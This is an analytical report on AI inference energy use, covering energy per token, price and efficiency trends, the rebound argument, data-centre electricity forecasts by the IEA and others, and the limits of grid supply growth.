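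Suppose a model uses 1,000 watt-hours per million output tokens. A year later, new chips run it for 500, and a smaller model matches its test scores for 100. But most users have switched to a larger model that uses 800. Energy per token has halved for the original model and fallen tenfold for the original level of capability, but for the users who switched, it has fallen by only a fifth. If the larger model also writes three times as many tokens per task, their energy use per task has more than doubled.

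Energy per token on a fixed model depends on the chips and on how operators use them. Operators can reduce it by batching requests or lowering numerical precision. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the weight data read at every decoding step to a quarter, usually with a small loss of accuracy. Google also uses speculative decoding, in which a small draft model writes the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. If the large model accepts four drafted tokens, it has read its weights once instead of four times. Rejected drafts waste some work, so the method saves the most energy when the next words are easy to predict.

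The energy needed for a fixed capability also falls when developers improve model designs and training methods. Sparse (mixture-of-experts) models divide their weights into blocks and use only a few for each token, so they need far less computation than a dense model of the same size. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one. According to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, smaller, specialised models increasingly match older general-purpose ones, especially on narrow tasks.

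Energy per token served also depends on which models users choose. The IEA notes that competition and users' expectations favour more capable models than a task needs. Reasoning and agents add tokens to each task. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely because models learn to use longer outputs well.

### How fast each is improving

Computation per watt on the leading AI chips has improved by 30–40% a year over the past decade, according to the IEA, and the gains are slowing. Raw computation is an incomplete measure of inference capacity, which also depends on memory and the links between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Li, estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If computation per watt improved by 35%, the chips'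 power draw grew about 1.9-fold and agent capacity per watt grew about 2.4-fold. The 2.4-fold gain is a rough guide to how much new hardware alone can cut energy per token.

Most of the faster rates come from prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

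Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, more slowly than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 9- to 900-fold. They think their estimate is lower partly because they priced whole tests rather than single tokens, so their figures include the extra tokens that reasoning models generate. They also left out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

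They tried to separate technical progress from competition by studying open models, which sell close to cost because any company can run them. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms. They compared this with an experiment in which energy efficiency improved 3.1-fold on constant hardware. However, that gain accumulated over two years, from 2023 to 2025, so it amounts to about 1.8-fold a year, well short of the fall in price.

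The IEA's headline claim is that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Its efficiency chapter supports this with Google's 33-fold figure and with falling costs per token, so the claim is not independent of those figures. It also does not control for the quality of the answers.

| Quantity | Change per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per watt, leading AI chips | 1.3- to 1.4-fold rise | 2016–2025 | IEA |
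| Price for a given test score, effect of algorithms alone | 3-fold fall | 2024–2025 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Price for a given test score, best-value models | 5- to 10-fold fall | 2024–2025 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Price for a given test score, cheapest model | 13-fold fall | 2023–2026 | Roodman and Bye |
| Energy per AI task | at least 10-fold fall | "recent years" | IEA |
| Energy for the median Gemini prompt | 33-fold fall | year to May 2025 | Elsworth and colleagues |
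| Cost of running frontier models on a test | 3- to 18-fold rise | 2024–2025 | Gundlach and colleagues |

Google's 33-fold fall is the only company measurement of energy in the table. Better chips can explain little of it, because dividing by 1.4 for a year of hardware progress still leaves a fall of about 24-fold. Elsworth and colleagues credit Google's software efficiency work. Because they report the average for whichever model handles the median prompt, moving ordinary prompts to a smaller model would also lower the figure.

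The last row shows the opposite trend because it tracks users who always want the best model. They pay more each year because frontier models have grown larger and reason for longer. Users content with last year's capability pay much less.

### Why price and energy can diverge

Electricity accounts for less than one cent of each dollar users pay for tokens, based on Couch's rate of 75 watt-hours per dollar at Anthropic's prices and an electricity price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Energy per token could double or halve with almost no direct effect on price. Most of the cost of serving a token is hardware, and the rest of the price includes staff, research and profit.

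Prices can therefore fall without any saving in energy. Litowitz and colleagues list six causes of cheaper inference. They say that better chips, lower precision, better software and smaller models save both energy and money, whereas competition and better training save only money. They are right about competition, but better training also saves energy when it lets a smaller model do the same job. The energy needed for a given capability then falls, even though each model still uses the same energy per token.

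The fall in prices looks partly commercial. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. A price drop saves no electricity when it comes from the end of such a premium or from a temporary discount. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, mentions one such discount, a 75% introductory cut on DeepSeek's V4 model.

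A memory shortage can also push up the price of tokens even as each new generation of chips uses less energy to produce them. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, according to the IEA.

### The growth identity

A forecaster who wants total electricity needs to know how energy per token served is changing, and can infer it from growth in tokens and electricity:

electricity growth = token growth ÷ growth in tokens per watt-hour

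Google's tokens grew 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026, and electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew by 50%, or 1.5-fold, in 2025, according to the IEA. If both growth rates applied to the same data centres, energy per token would have fallen between four- and fivefold (6.7 / 1.5 ≈ 4.5). That is much slower than the fall in energy for Google's median prompt, but much faster than the improvement in chips.

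The result is only indicative because it combines one company's tokens with the electricity used by AI-focused data centres worldwide. With Exponential View's fourteenfold growth in world tokens, the fall would be more than ninefold. The electricity figure also includes training. If inference rose from 60% to 70% of the total over the year, electricity for inference grew 1.75-fold, and energy per token, based on the company's tokens, fell only 3.8-fold.

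The dates do not match either. Annual electricity growth compares the 2024 average with the 2025 average, so it roughly covers mid-2024 to mid-2025. Google's tokens grew about 50-fold in the year to May 2025, which, with a 50% rise in electricity, would imply a 33-fold fall in energy per token. The match with the figure for Google's median prompt is a coincidence. Much of AI's electricity in 2024 probably went to work that nobody counted in tokens, and including that work exaggerates the fall. If only a tenth of the 2024 electricity served tokens and the amount used for everything else stayed constant, a 50% rise in the total would mean a sixfold rise in electricity for tokens, and energy per token would have fallen about eightfold.

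The average energy per token can fall sharply without any gain in efficiency if the mix of tokens changes. Quilici and colleagues report that agents, whose tokens are mostly cached, now dominate inference traffic. By the blended figures calculated earlier, agents use 64 watt-hours per million tokens and uncached requests use 560. If agents rose from 10% of tokens to 60% and these figures stayed the same, the average would fall from 510 to 262, almost by half.

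Using one company for both terms avoids some of these problems, but Google's total electricity use is a poor denominator for its tokens. Joshi thinks generative AI almost certainly caused the jump in Google's electricity use. Judging by its announcements, Google processed about 10 quadrillion tokens in 2025. Even at 560 watt-hours per million tokens, those would take 5.6 terawatt-hours, less than half of the 12 terawatt-hours Google added. Training, video generation and the company's other services probably account for much of the rest.

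### The rebound argument

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would not save coal. James Watt's improved steam engine had made coal worth burning in industries that had never used it, and England's consumption soared. Litowitz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI, claiming that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold, so total energy use rises. The argument has four premises:

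1. Using less energy per token lowers the cost of serving it.
2. Providers pass the saving on to users.
3. Users respond by increasing their token use by a larger factor than the price fell.
4. Providers have the capacity to serve the extra tokens, which take as much energy each as the others.

How much an efficiency gain lowers the cost of a token depends on how engineers achieve it. Halving a chip's power draw without changing its speed or purchase price barely lowers the cost, because electricity is a small part of it. If a chip instead serves twice as many tokens at the same power and price, both the energy and the hardware cost per token fall by half. Batching, lower precision and speculative decoding let a chip serve more tokens, so they are more likely to cause a rebound.

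The users' response depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If price falls in proportion to energy per token, the effect on total electricity is:

change in electricity = (efficiency gain)^(elasticity − 1)

| Price elasticity | Tokens after a tenfold gain | Total electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times as many | 0.16 times as much |
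| 0.7 | 5 times as many | half as much |
| 1 | 10 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 16 times as many | 1.6 times as much |

Cheaper tokens raise token use at any elasticity above zero, but total electricity use rises only if the elasticity exceeds 1. The threshold is higher when providers keep some of the saving. If a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers the price only threefold, the elasticity has to exceed 2.1 for electricity use to rise.

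There seems to be no published measurement of the elasticity of token demand. Dividing the logarithm of fourteenfold token growth by that of a 13-fold price fall gives 1.03, almost exactly at the threshold of 1, but this attributes all the growth to price. Models also improved, new products appeared and more people heard about them. The 13-fold fall could also be the wrong figure to use, since people who moved to better models did not see their costs fall that much.

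Spending data have the same weakness. If only the price changes, a price cut raises total spending when the elasticity is above 1. The IEA reports that revenue at the major model providers rose fivefold in a year, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year. But the providers' active users also tripled, and Anthropic's computing spending includes training. Litowitz and colleagues cite the surge in demand after DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in January 2025, but that doesn't show how much of the surge the lower price caused.

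Elasticity probably differs a great deal between uses. Someone who asks a chatbot four questions a day will not ask forty just because the answers cost less to generate. Employees who use up a fixed budget have an elasticity of 1, since halving the price doubles the tokens they can buy. Businesses may have a higher elasticity for jobs that are not yet worth the cost, such as running an agent over every old invoice. Free services have no price for users to respond to, so their use depends on what the provider thinks it can afford. Google, for example, could add summaries to more searches if each summary took less computation.

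When computing capacity is short, efficiency gains can leave electricity use unchanged, regardless of how elastic demand is at normal prices. If users already want more tokens than the machines can serve, an operator that doubles its tokens per watt-hour will keep the machines running just as hard and meet more of the demand. Google was supply constrained in July 2026, so its efficiency gains at that time probably increased the number of tokens it served and did little to reduce its electricity use.

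Efficiency has kept up with demand before. Mytton points out that digital services grew rapidly in the 2010s while data-centre electricity use rose much more slowly. Companies moved work from inefficient server rooms to large, well-run cloud sites and kept their machines busier. AI developers started in such sites, so they cannot make the same saving. The 2010s disprove the claim that efficiency always raises total electricity use, but they are weak evidence that it will limit AI's electricity use.

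### Price against income in the long run

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Litowitz and colleagues about price. Kim, Ahn and colleagues added AI computing to GCAM, a model of the energy system and the economy, and ran scenarios for the United States to 2050. With energy per operation fixed, AI data centres use about 830 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, around a tenth of the country's electricity. Changing the price elasticity from 0.7 to 0.2 or 1.2 changes electricity demand by no more than 5%. But raising the income elasticity, the response of demand to economic growth, from 2.5 to 3.5 increases electricity demand by about 150%.

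Demand responded weakly to price largely because of how the test was designed. The runs held energy per operation fixed, so there was little to change the price of AI computing. If a change of 0.5 in elasticity alters demand by only 5%, the price must have changed by about 10%. If the price fell 13-fold, an elasticity of 0.2 would raise use 1.7-fold and one of 1.2 would raise it 22-fold. The result therefore suggests that modest changes in electricity prices would not restrain AI much, which is plausible, but it does not test the rebound argument. Kim and colleagues also took their elasticities from research on other digital services rather than measuring them for AI.

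Rising income cannot explain today's growth in token use. If the economy grows 2% a year, even an income elasticity of 3.5 raises demand by only 7% a year, while token use has been growing fourteenfold. Income could matter more in a mature market where prices have settled and most people already use AI, which is closer to the 2050 market in the model.

The scenarios are more useful for judging how long efficiency gains must last. In one, computing performance per unit of energy doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, and growing demand outweighs the gains only if the income elasticity is very high. In another, performance per unit of energy improves by about 180% a decade, and demand outweighs the gains even at moderate elasticities. Kim and colleagues treat the faster case as a stress test because it produces implausibly low electricity use, but its improvement rate of 34% a year is in line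 with what chips have achieved. The model measures AI output in computing operations, so it does not separately represent algorithms that do the same job with fewer operations.

### How long the gains can last

The energy used per token is still far above the physical minimum. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Counting 12 bits per token, Litowitz and colleagues calculate a floor of 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. They estimate that an output token now takes about 1.8 joules, or 5 × 10¹⁹ times as much. If efficiency improved by 35% a year, reaching the floor would take about 150 years.

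That floor is too low to be a practical guide, because generating a token takes around a trillion arithmetic operations and each erases many bits. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that today's logic gates use a thousand to a million times the Landauer limit per switch. If the number of operations per token stays the same, better gates could therefore improve efficiency at most a thousandfold to a millionfold, which would take 23 to 46 years at 35% improvement a year. Further gains would require fewer operations or a different kind of computing.

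Engineering limits will restrict savings much sooner. Google's average PUE is already 1.09, so eliminating all building overhead would save only 8% of its data-centre electricity. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit weights cuts the amount of weight data read fourfold, but going from 4 bits to 1 could cut it only fourfold again and would probably reduce quality seriously. Once operators have filled their idle machines, they can't save more energy that way. Sparse models also have limits. Gundlach and colleagues found that dense models remained more cost-efficient at the lowest levels of accuracy, and suggest that the blocks of a sparse model stop being useful below some minimum size.

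Chips should keep improving, though moving data takes a growing share of the energy. The IEA describes two responses: stacking memory directly on processors and replacing electrical links with optical ones. Optical links between racks are entering production, and those between chips should follow in 2027 or 2028, but their effect on total electricity use is uncertain. Older machines also stay in service for years, and operators cannot easily change a building's cooling system, so average efficiency lags behind that of the newest equipment.

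Better models may offer the largest remaining gains, but these gains also slow down for any given task. Besides the drop from 75-fold to 4.7-fold that Roodman and Bye found, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on a science test and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The average decline stays fast because new capabilities keep entering at high prices. Projections that extend an average can therefore be badly wrong. Over five years, a 13-fold annual fall compounds to about 370,000-fold, while a 35% annual gain in computation per watt compounds to 4.5-fold.

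## How data-centre electricity forecasts are made

Most forecasters predict data-centre electricity use by counting equipment, because factories can make only so many servers and a server's power draw is fairly well known. Few multiply the number of tokens by the energy per token. The number of tokens has recently risen by around a factor of ten a year while the energy per token has fallen by about as much, so a small error in either rate would compound into a large one by 2030.

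### Server shipments

The IEA uses a method that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed over two decades. It starts from market researchers' figures for the servers that manufacturers have shipped and expect to ship. Adding up recent years' shipments and subtracting worn-out machines gives the number in service. The average power of each server is:

average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

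Utilisation is the share of a server's computing capacity that is in use. The IEA then adds the electricity used by storage drives and network equipment, and multiplies the total by the PUE for each region and type of data centre.

Suppose a server with eight AI chips draws 7.1 kilowatts when busy and 2 kilowatts when idle. At 60% utilisation it averages 5.1 kilowatts. With a PUE of 1.13, it uses 50 megawatt-hours a year, so a million such servers use 50 terawatt-hours. At 40% utilisation they would use 40 terawatt-hours, and at 80% they would use 60.

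Utilisation is one of the weaker inputs, because companies rarely disclose it. The IEA takes utilisation, idle power and server lifetimes from American estimates and applies them worldwide. If shipments are steady, keeping servers for six years instead of five puts 20% more of them in service. The effect is smaller when shipments are growing quickly, because most servers are then new.

In the IEA's central forecast, annual shipments of AI chips rise 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, while the electricity used by AI-focused data centres more than triples, to 465 terawatt-hours. Electricity use grows faster than shipments partly because each year's new servers add to those already running.

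The method works best for the world as a whole over a few years. The IEA divides the total between countries using market data, project databases and an index of how digital each economy is, so its national figures are less certain. Manufacturers' plans extend only about five years ahead, and the IEA calls its numbers for 2035 exploratory. In the short run, the forecast can also be too high, because it includes electricity for chips that have shipped but are sitting in a warehouse until their building has power.

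### Projects and connection requests

Grid planners count announced projects and requests for grid connections, because server shipments do not show which power lines will need reinforcing. According to the IEA, the commercial projects planned at the start of 2026 would at least double the world's data-centre capacity if developers built them all. That count includes many projects that nobody will build, and it omits data centres that companies run for their own use, which consumed 115 terawatt-hours in 2025, almost a quarter of all data-centre electricity use.

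The second problem can be large, as it is in Texas. In December 2024, large customers had asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, for 63 gigawatts of connections, and about three-quarters of these customers were data centres. The total reached 130 gigawatts four months later and more than 230 by January 2026. The whole state has never drawn more than 85 gigawatts at once. If data centres still account for three-quarters of the requests, their share is about 170 gigawatts in Texas alone. The IEA expects the entire United States to add 48 gigawatts of data-centre capacity between 2025 and 2030.

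Requesting a connection costs little compared with what the connection is worth, and the wait can last years, so developers have good reason to apply early and in several places. A developer who wants one 500-megawatt site might apply to four utilities and build wherever the connection comes first. Each utility sees a plausible project and includes it in its forecast, so together the forecasts include 2 gigawatts for a single 500-megawatt site. Duplicates also arise when several developers compete to house the same AI company's servers and each applies for a connection. Other applicants are speculators who have no tenant and hope to sell the site once they have a connection.

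Planners can discount these requests according to how far each project has advanced. Suppose a queue has 60 gigawatts of early enquiries, 30 under study and 10 with approval. If a planner expects developers to build 10%, 50% and 90% of these respectively, the expected total is 30 gigawatts. If the finished sites draw at most 70% of what they requested, the forecast for peak load falls to 21 gigawatts, about a fifth of the original queue.

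These percentages are hypothetical, and realistic ones are hard to find because past completion rates come from a time when projects were smaller and fewer developers were competing. Discounting also puts demand from duplicate requests in the wrong places. If a planner gives each of the developer's four requests a weight of 25%, the national total is correct at 500 megawatts, but the plan puts 125 megawatts in each of four places when one will need 500 and the others nothing.

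Before forecasting, many grid operators are trying to remove connection requests that are unlikely to go ahead. The IEA describes reforms that require developers to pay more upfront, prove that their projects are ready and move faster once they are in the queue. Larger payments should deter speculators without tenants, but a large technology company may still pay several deposits to keep its options open.

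The IEA's forecast implies a steep discount on developers' plans in some regions. Developers have planned almost 10 gigawatts of data centres in the Middle East, yet the IEA expects capacity there to rise only from 0.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 0.7 in 2030. Completing a single one-gigawatt campus would make that forecast too low by more than half. Even projects close to their opening date can be delayed. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that only a third of the 12 gigawatts of American campuses planned for 2026 were under construction.

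### Extending past growth

Another approach extrapolates from the growth of computing or of the companies that provide it. Epoch AI projects that American AI data centres will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 by 2030, an increase of 58% a year. Horton points out that the same growth rate would bring them to 500 gigawatts by 2035, which she says would use more electricity than all Americans buy today. Her comparison is true only if the data centres run close to full power. At an average of 70%, they would use about 3,100 terawatt-hours a year, compared with roughly 4,000 for the whole country in 2023.

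Horton uses the calculation to argue that companies must invest in power now if they want growth to continue, not as a forecast. She also considers a possible future in which growth slows without anyone choosing it. The extrapolation cannot show when such a slowdown would start, because it includes nothing that could cause one.

The assumed growth rate can also determine the forecast. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) projected electricity use at Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple. They assumed that the companies' sites would expand at 15%, 25% or 35%, and combined these rates with each company's expected share of AI work. In their projections, total use rises from 118 terawatt-hours in 2024 to between 239 and 295 in 2030, or 13–17% a year. But the IEA found that the combined use of Amazon, Microsoft,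 Google and Meta grew by 20% in 2024. If use at all six companies grew at that rate every year, it would reach about 350 terawatt-hours in 2030, well above the top of the projected range.

### Starting from use

Forecasters can also start from what people do with AI and multiply the number of users by the energy each uses in a day. Bahi's figure for a developer working with coding agents is 2,150 watt-hours a day. If a billion people used that much, they would need 785 terawatt-hours a year, and 100 million would need 78. Idle machines and training would add to this. The larger difficulty is guessing how many people will use AI this way in 2030 and how much energy each will use per day.

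These models are much less precise than server counts, but only they can start from how much AI people want, so later sections use them. Suppose customers in 2030 want enough AI to fill 40 gigawatts of new AI servers a year, but factories can make only 20, about the rate in the IEA's central forecast. A forecast based on shipments will include the 20 gigawatts that factories make but not the other 20 that customers want.

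Grid connection requests are a closer measure of demand, since developers apply because they expect customers. But developers also apply because they are competing for sites and applying costs little. Past growth in computing has the same limitation as shipments, because shortages of chips and power were already restricting it.

The IEA's revisions show that its forecasts depend little on user demand. In 2025 its highest case projected that data-centre electricity use would triple by 2030, to about 1,250 terawatt-hours. In April 2026 the IEA cut that figure by about a fifth, to 1,008 terawatt-hours, mainly because equipment shortages and local opposition had made rapid construction less likely. It made this cut even though the major AI providers' users and revenue had grown severalfold in a year.

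Forecasts based on supply can also be too high. If AI companies cannot find enough paying customers, they may leave servers idle or cancel orders, and electricity use will fall short of what the planned shipments imply.

### The leading projections

The IEA publishes four cases for 2030:

- The Base Case is its central forecast.
- The Lift-Off Case assumes faster adoption of AI and that the industry gradually overcomes shortages of equipment and grid connections.
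- The High Efficiency Case has the same demand for AI and digital services as the Base Case, but models and data centres use less energy.
- The Headwinds Case combines slower adoption with weaker investment and local delays.

The Base Case has stayed at 945 terawatt-hours since April 2025, though the IEA usually rounds it to 950. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, gives roughly 1,000 in the Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). This scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force. In *IEA*, an article for Carbon Brief, Evans (2026) says the outlook's main scenarios changed little from the year before. The new figure is about 6% above the Base Case, but part of the difference could be rounding.

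Bahi lists two other widely used projections. Gartner, a market research firm, puts the world's data-centre electricity use at 447 terawatt-hours in 2025, 565 in 2026 and more than 1,200 by 2030. It attributes 31% of the 2026 total to AI servers, which suggests that it also counts servers. In 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that American data centres would use 325–580 terawatt-hours by 2028, or 6.7–12% of the country's electricity, up from 176 terawatt-hours and 4.4% in 2023.

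The table converts these projections to the same units. The per-person figures use today's populations, 8.3 billion for the world and about 340 million for the United States, so they slightly overstate future use per person.

| Projection | Year | TWh per year | Average GW | kWh per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **World** | | | | |
| IEA, estimate | 2025 | 485 | 55 | 0.16 |
| Gartner | 2026 | 565 | 64 | 0.19 |
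| IEA, Headwinds | 2030 | 833 | 95 | 0.27 |
| IEA, High Efficiency | 2030 | 868 | 99 | 0.29 |
| IEA, Base | 2030 | 945 | 108 | 0.31 |
| IEA, Lift-Off | 2030 | 1,008 | 115 | 0.33 |
| Gartner | 2030 | over 1,200 | over 136 | over 0.39 |
| **United States** | | | | |
| IEA, estimate | 2025 | 224 | 26 | 1.8 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | 2028 | 325–580 | 37–66 | 2.6–4.7 |
| IEA, Base | 2030 | 426 | 49 | 3.4 |
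| Epoch AI, AI data centres only | 2030 | up to 438 | up to 50 | up to 3.5 |

The American figures per person are about 11 times the world average, but data centres in the United States also serve customers in many other countries. The table therefore shows where the power stations must be, not how much AI each nation uses.

Data centres would use a small share of the world's electricity in 2030 even under the highest of these projections. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast of 33,600 terawatt-hours of total demand that year. Data centres would account for 2.8% of that in the Base Case and 3.6% if they used 1,200 terawatt-hours.

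The IEA's four cases for 2030 lie within 12% of the Base Case, even though token use has been growing fourteenfold a year. Doing the same work more efficiently lowers the forecast by only 8%. The cases are close together because they all depend on how fast manufacturers and builders can add equipment, so the range does not measure how uncertain demand is. The range for 2035, when equipment shortages have had time to ease, is much wider, from 942 to 1,637 terawatt-hours.

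The Gartner and IEA forecasts differ mainly after 2026. The IEA's Base Case grows by 14% a year, which would bring it to about 555 terawatt-hours in 2026, close to Gartner's 565. To reach Gartner's 1,200 terawatt-hours in 2030, demand would have to grow by about 21% a year from 2026.

Assuming steady growth, the IEA's Base Case puts electricity use by US data centres at about 330 terawatt-hours in 2028, near the bottom of the Berkeley range. Some of the difference arises because the IEA starts from a lower estimate for 2023, 154 terawatt-hours, which is an eighth below Berkeley's. Because the IEA uses Berkeley's method and many of its inputs, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts.

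Epoch AI's projection of 50 gigawatts looks much higher than the IEA's because it is for capacity, while the IEA's is for electricity use. Running at full power all year, 50 gigawatts of capacity would use 438 terawatt-hours, slightly more than the 426 terawatt-hours the IEA expects all American data centres to use. But the IEA's figure is based on 100 gigawatts of installed capacity running at about half power on average. In the IEA's Base Case for 2030, AI-focused sites account for about half of the world's data-centre electricity. If they have the same share of American capacity, the IEA's forecast also implies about 50 gigawatts for AI.

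For 2025, the same calculation gives about 16 gigawatts, three times Epoch AI's figure. The two forecasts therefore differ more on how much AI capacity existed in 2025 than on how much there will be in 2030, probably because they are based on different definitions of AI capacity.

### What past forecasts got wrong

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in the magazine *Forbes* that the digital economy could be using half of America's electricity within a decade. Even in 2023, data centres used only 4.4% of the country's electricity. Huber and Mills also counted computers in homes and offices, but these could not have made up the difference.

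The power industry made a costly overestimate of demand at around the same time. Horton reports that companies added more than 200 gigawatts of power plants in the United States between 2000 and 2005, but the expected demand disappeared. By 2005 ABB, a leading transformer maker, was closing factories and cutting a tenth of the staff in its transformer business.

Forecasts that data-centre electricity use would grow along with digital services proved wrong in the 2010s because data centres became more efficient. Eric Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, found that computing in the world's data centres grew about sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their energy use rose by only 6%. Computing grew by about 25% a year, and energy per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year, so the two almost cancelled out.

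Extending the 2010–2018 trend would have led to the opposite mistake of forecasting too little growth. At that period's growth rate, data-centre electricity use would rise by about 5% in seven years. According to the IEA, it rose by 35% in two years, from 360 terawatt-hours in 2023 to 485 in 2025.

The main change since the 2010s is that computing grows faster. AI chips' computation per watt improves by 30–40% a year, somewhat faster than the efficiency of data centres as a whole improved in the 2010s. That would have more than offset 25% annual growth in computing, but it cannot offset the 160% growth in AI computing capacity that Li estimated for the past year.

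Today's forecasts also rest on more evidence than the 1999 claim did. Electricity use is already rising quickly, and companies have ordered much of the equipment for the next year or two. The IEA's projection for 2025 was about right, with growth of 17%. But a one-year projection is easy to get right, because most of the servers that will run that year are already installed or on order when it begins.

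Forecasts for 2030 depend on equipment that nobody has bought yet. The IEA estimates that its Base Case requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can pay from their own funds. Investors became more cautious in late 2025, and share prices of the large cloud companies stopped rising even as those companies planned to spend 75% more in 2026. If lenders and shareholders lose confidence that AI will earn enough to repay them, electricity use could fall below the Base Case even if chips and power are plentiful.

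## How fast electricity supply can grow

A developer can build a data centre in one to two years, according to the IEA, but in many countries may wait five to ten years to connect it to the grid. These waits occur even though the world adds about ten times as much electricity each year as data centre growth requires. The shortage is mostly local, and "supply" can mean several things, including the electricity generated worldwide and the grid connections available at a particular site.

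### Four things called supply

Yearly generation is the energy that power plants produce over a year. Capacity at peak is the power that plants can dependably provide in the hour of highest demand. A solar farm adds to yearly generation, but not to capacity at peak if the peak comes on a winter evening. Delivery to a site is the power that lines and substations can carry to one place. A grid connection is the approved and built link through which a data centre draws a stated amount of that power. A grid operator may sign the connection agreement years before anyone builds the link.

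A country can have spare electricity over a year and still be unable to power a new data centre, because peak demand and local power lines also limit supply. Suppose a country's plants could generate 500 terawatt-hours a year and its customers use 400. A one-gigawatt data centre would use about 6 terawatt-hours a year, so the spare 100 could supply 16 of them. On the coldest evening, however, demand reaches 80 gigawatts. The plants can dependably provide 86, and the grid operator must hold 4 in reserve for breakdowns, which leaves enough for two data centres. At the site the developer has chosen, two lines can carry 600 megawatts each, and either must be able to serve the area alone if the other fails. Local customers already use 500 megawatts, so the operator can offer the developer only 100, a tenth of what the data centre needs.

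Signed connections can also reserve power that nobody uses. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body cited by the IEA, found that the largest cloud companies' sites drew 75% of their connected power on average, while smaller sites that house several companies' servers drew 57%.

Rob Gramlich, who heads the consulting firm Grid Strategies, expects a power shortage to make new customers wait for connections rather than cause widespread blackouts. Utilities generally don't connect customers they cannot serve reliably, he said in Osmonbekov (2026), *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*. But the chief executive of Exelon, a large American utility, has warned that some regions could face rolling blackouts as soon as 2027.

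### What the power industry adds each year

World electricity use grew by 3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. That is more than 800 terawatt-hours, and the agency's forecast for 2030 implies average growth of about 1,000 a year until then. In 2021, as economies reopened after the pandemic, use grew by more than 1,500, although much of the extra electricity came from plants that had run less in 2020. A reasonable range for world growth is therefore 1,000 to 1,500 terawatt-hours a year. Even the low end is twice what all data centres used in 2025. These figures measure growth in consumption, and the industry could probably build faster with several years' notice.

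The United States adds much less. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) puts data centres' share of American electricity use at 1.9% in 2018 (76 terawatt-hours) and 4.8% in 2025 (more than 200). Those shares imply total US use of about 4,000 terawatt-hours in 2018 and 4,200 in 2025. Berkeley's figures for 2023 also imply 4,000, so nearly all the growth came after 2023, at up to 100 terawatt-hours a year. Gramlich attributes about half of current growth to data centres. The IEA expects data centres to add 40 terawatt-hours a year until 2030, so total growth would be about 80 terawatt-hours a year if that share holds.

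China adds five or six times as much as that. Its National Energy Administration reported that consumption rose 5% in 2025, or roughly 500 terawatt-hours, to about 10,400 terawatt-hours. The increase is equivalent to an average of 57 gigawatts, slightly more than all the world's data centres drew. China also built more than 500 gigawatts of power plants that year, mostly solar and wind, while the United States built about 50, including batteries.

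A widely repeated comparison makes the American position look worse than it is. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports the insurance broker Howden's finding that power to data centres has risen 19% a year since 2000 while grid capacity has grown 2%. The 19% is about right for recent years, because the IEA's estimates for American data centres rose 21% a year between 2023 and 2025. But 19% a year for 25 years would be a 77-fold increase, which is hard to believe when data centres' energy use worldwide barely rose between 2010 and 2018.

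The two rates also apply to very different amounts. Howden estimates that data centres account for about 5% of American grid capacity, so 19% growth in their demand equals just under 1% of the grid. That is about half of the grid's 2% growth, which matches Gramlich's estimate. If both rates continued, data centres would need all of the grid's growth by 2030.

Howden also calculates that data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power, about 110 gigawatts, from off-grid sources by 2030 to keep their share of grid capacity at 5%. The firm considers this unlikely. The calculation implies about 190 gigawatts of data centres, almost twice the capacity the IEA expects, and nothing requires their share to stay at 5%.

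### Capacity at peak and the incentive to build

Electricity supply is tighter at times of peak demand than over the year as a whole. In 2025, NERC, which monitors the reliability of North American grids, projected that summer peak demand would grow by more than 224 gigawatts in ten years. That growth was 69% higher than it had projected a year earlier. PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., pays plants to be available at peak and sets the price by auction. Crosier and colleagues report that PJM's demand forecast for 2028–29 rose by roughly 2 gigawatts, mostly because of data centres, but its July 2026 auction attracted only about 0.525 gigawatts of new supply.

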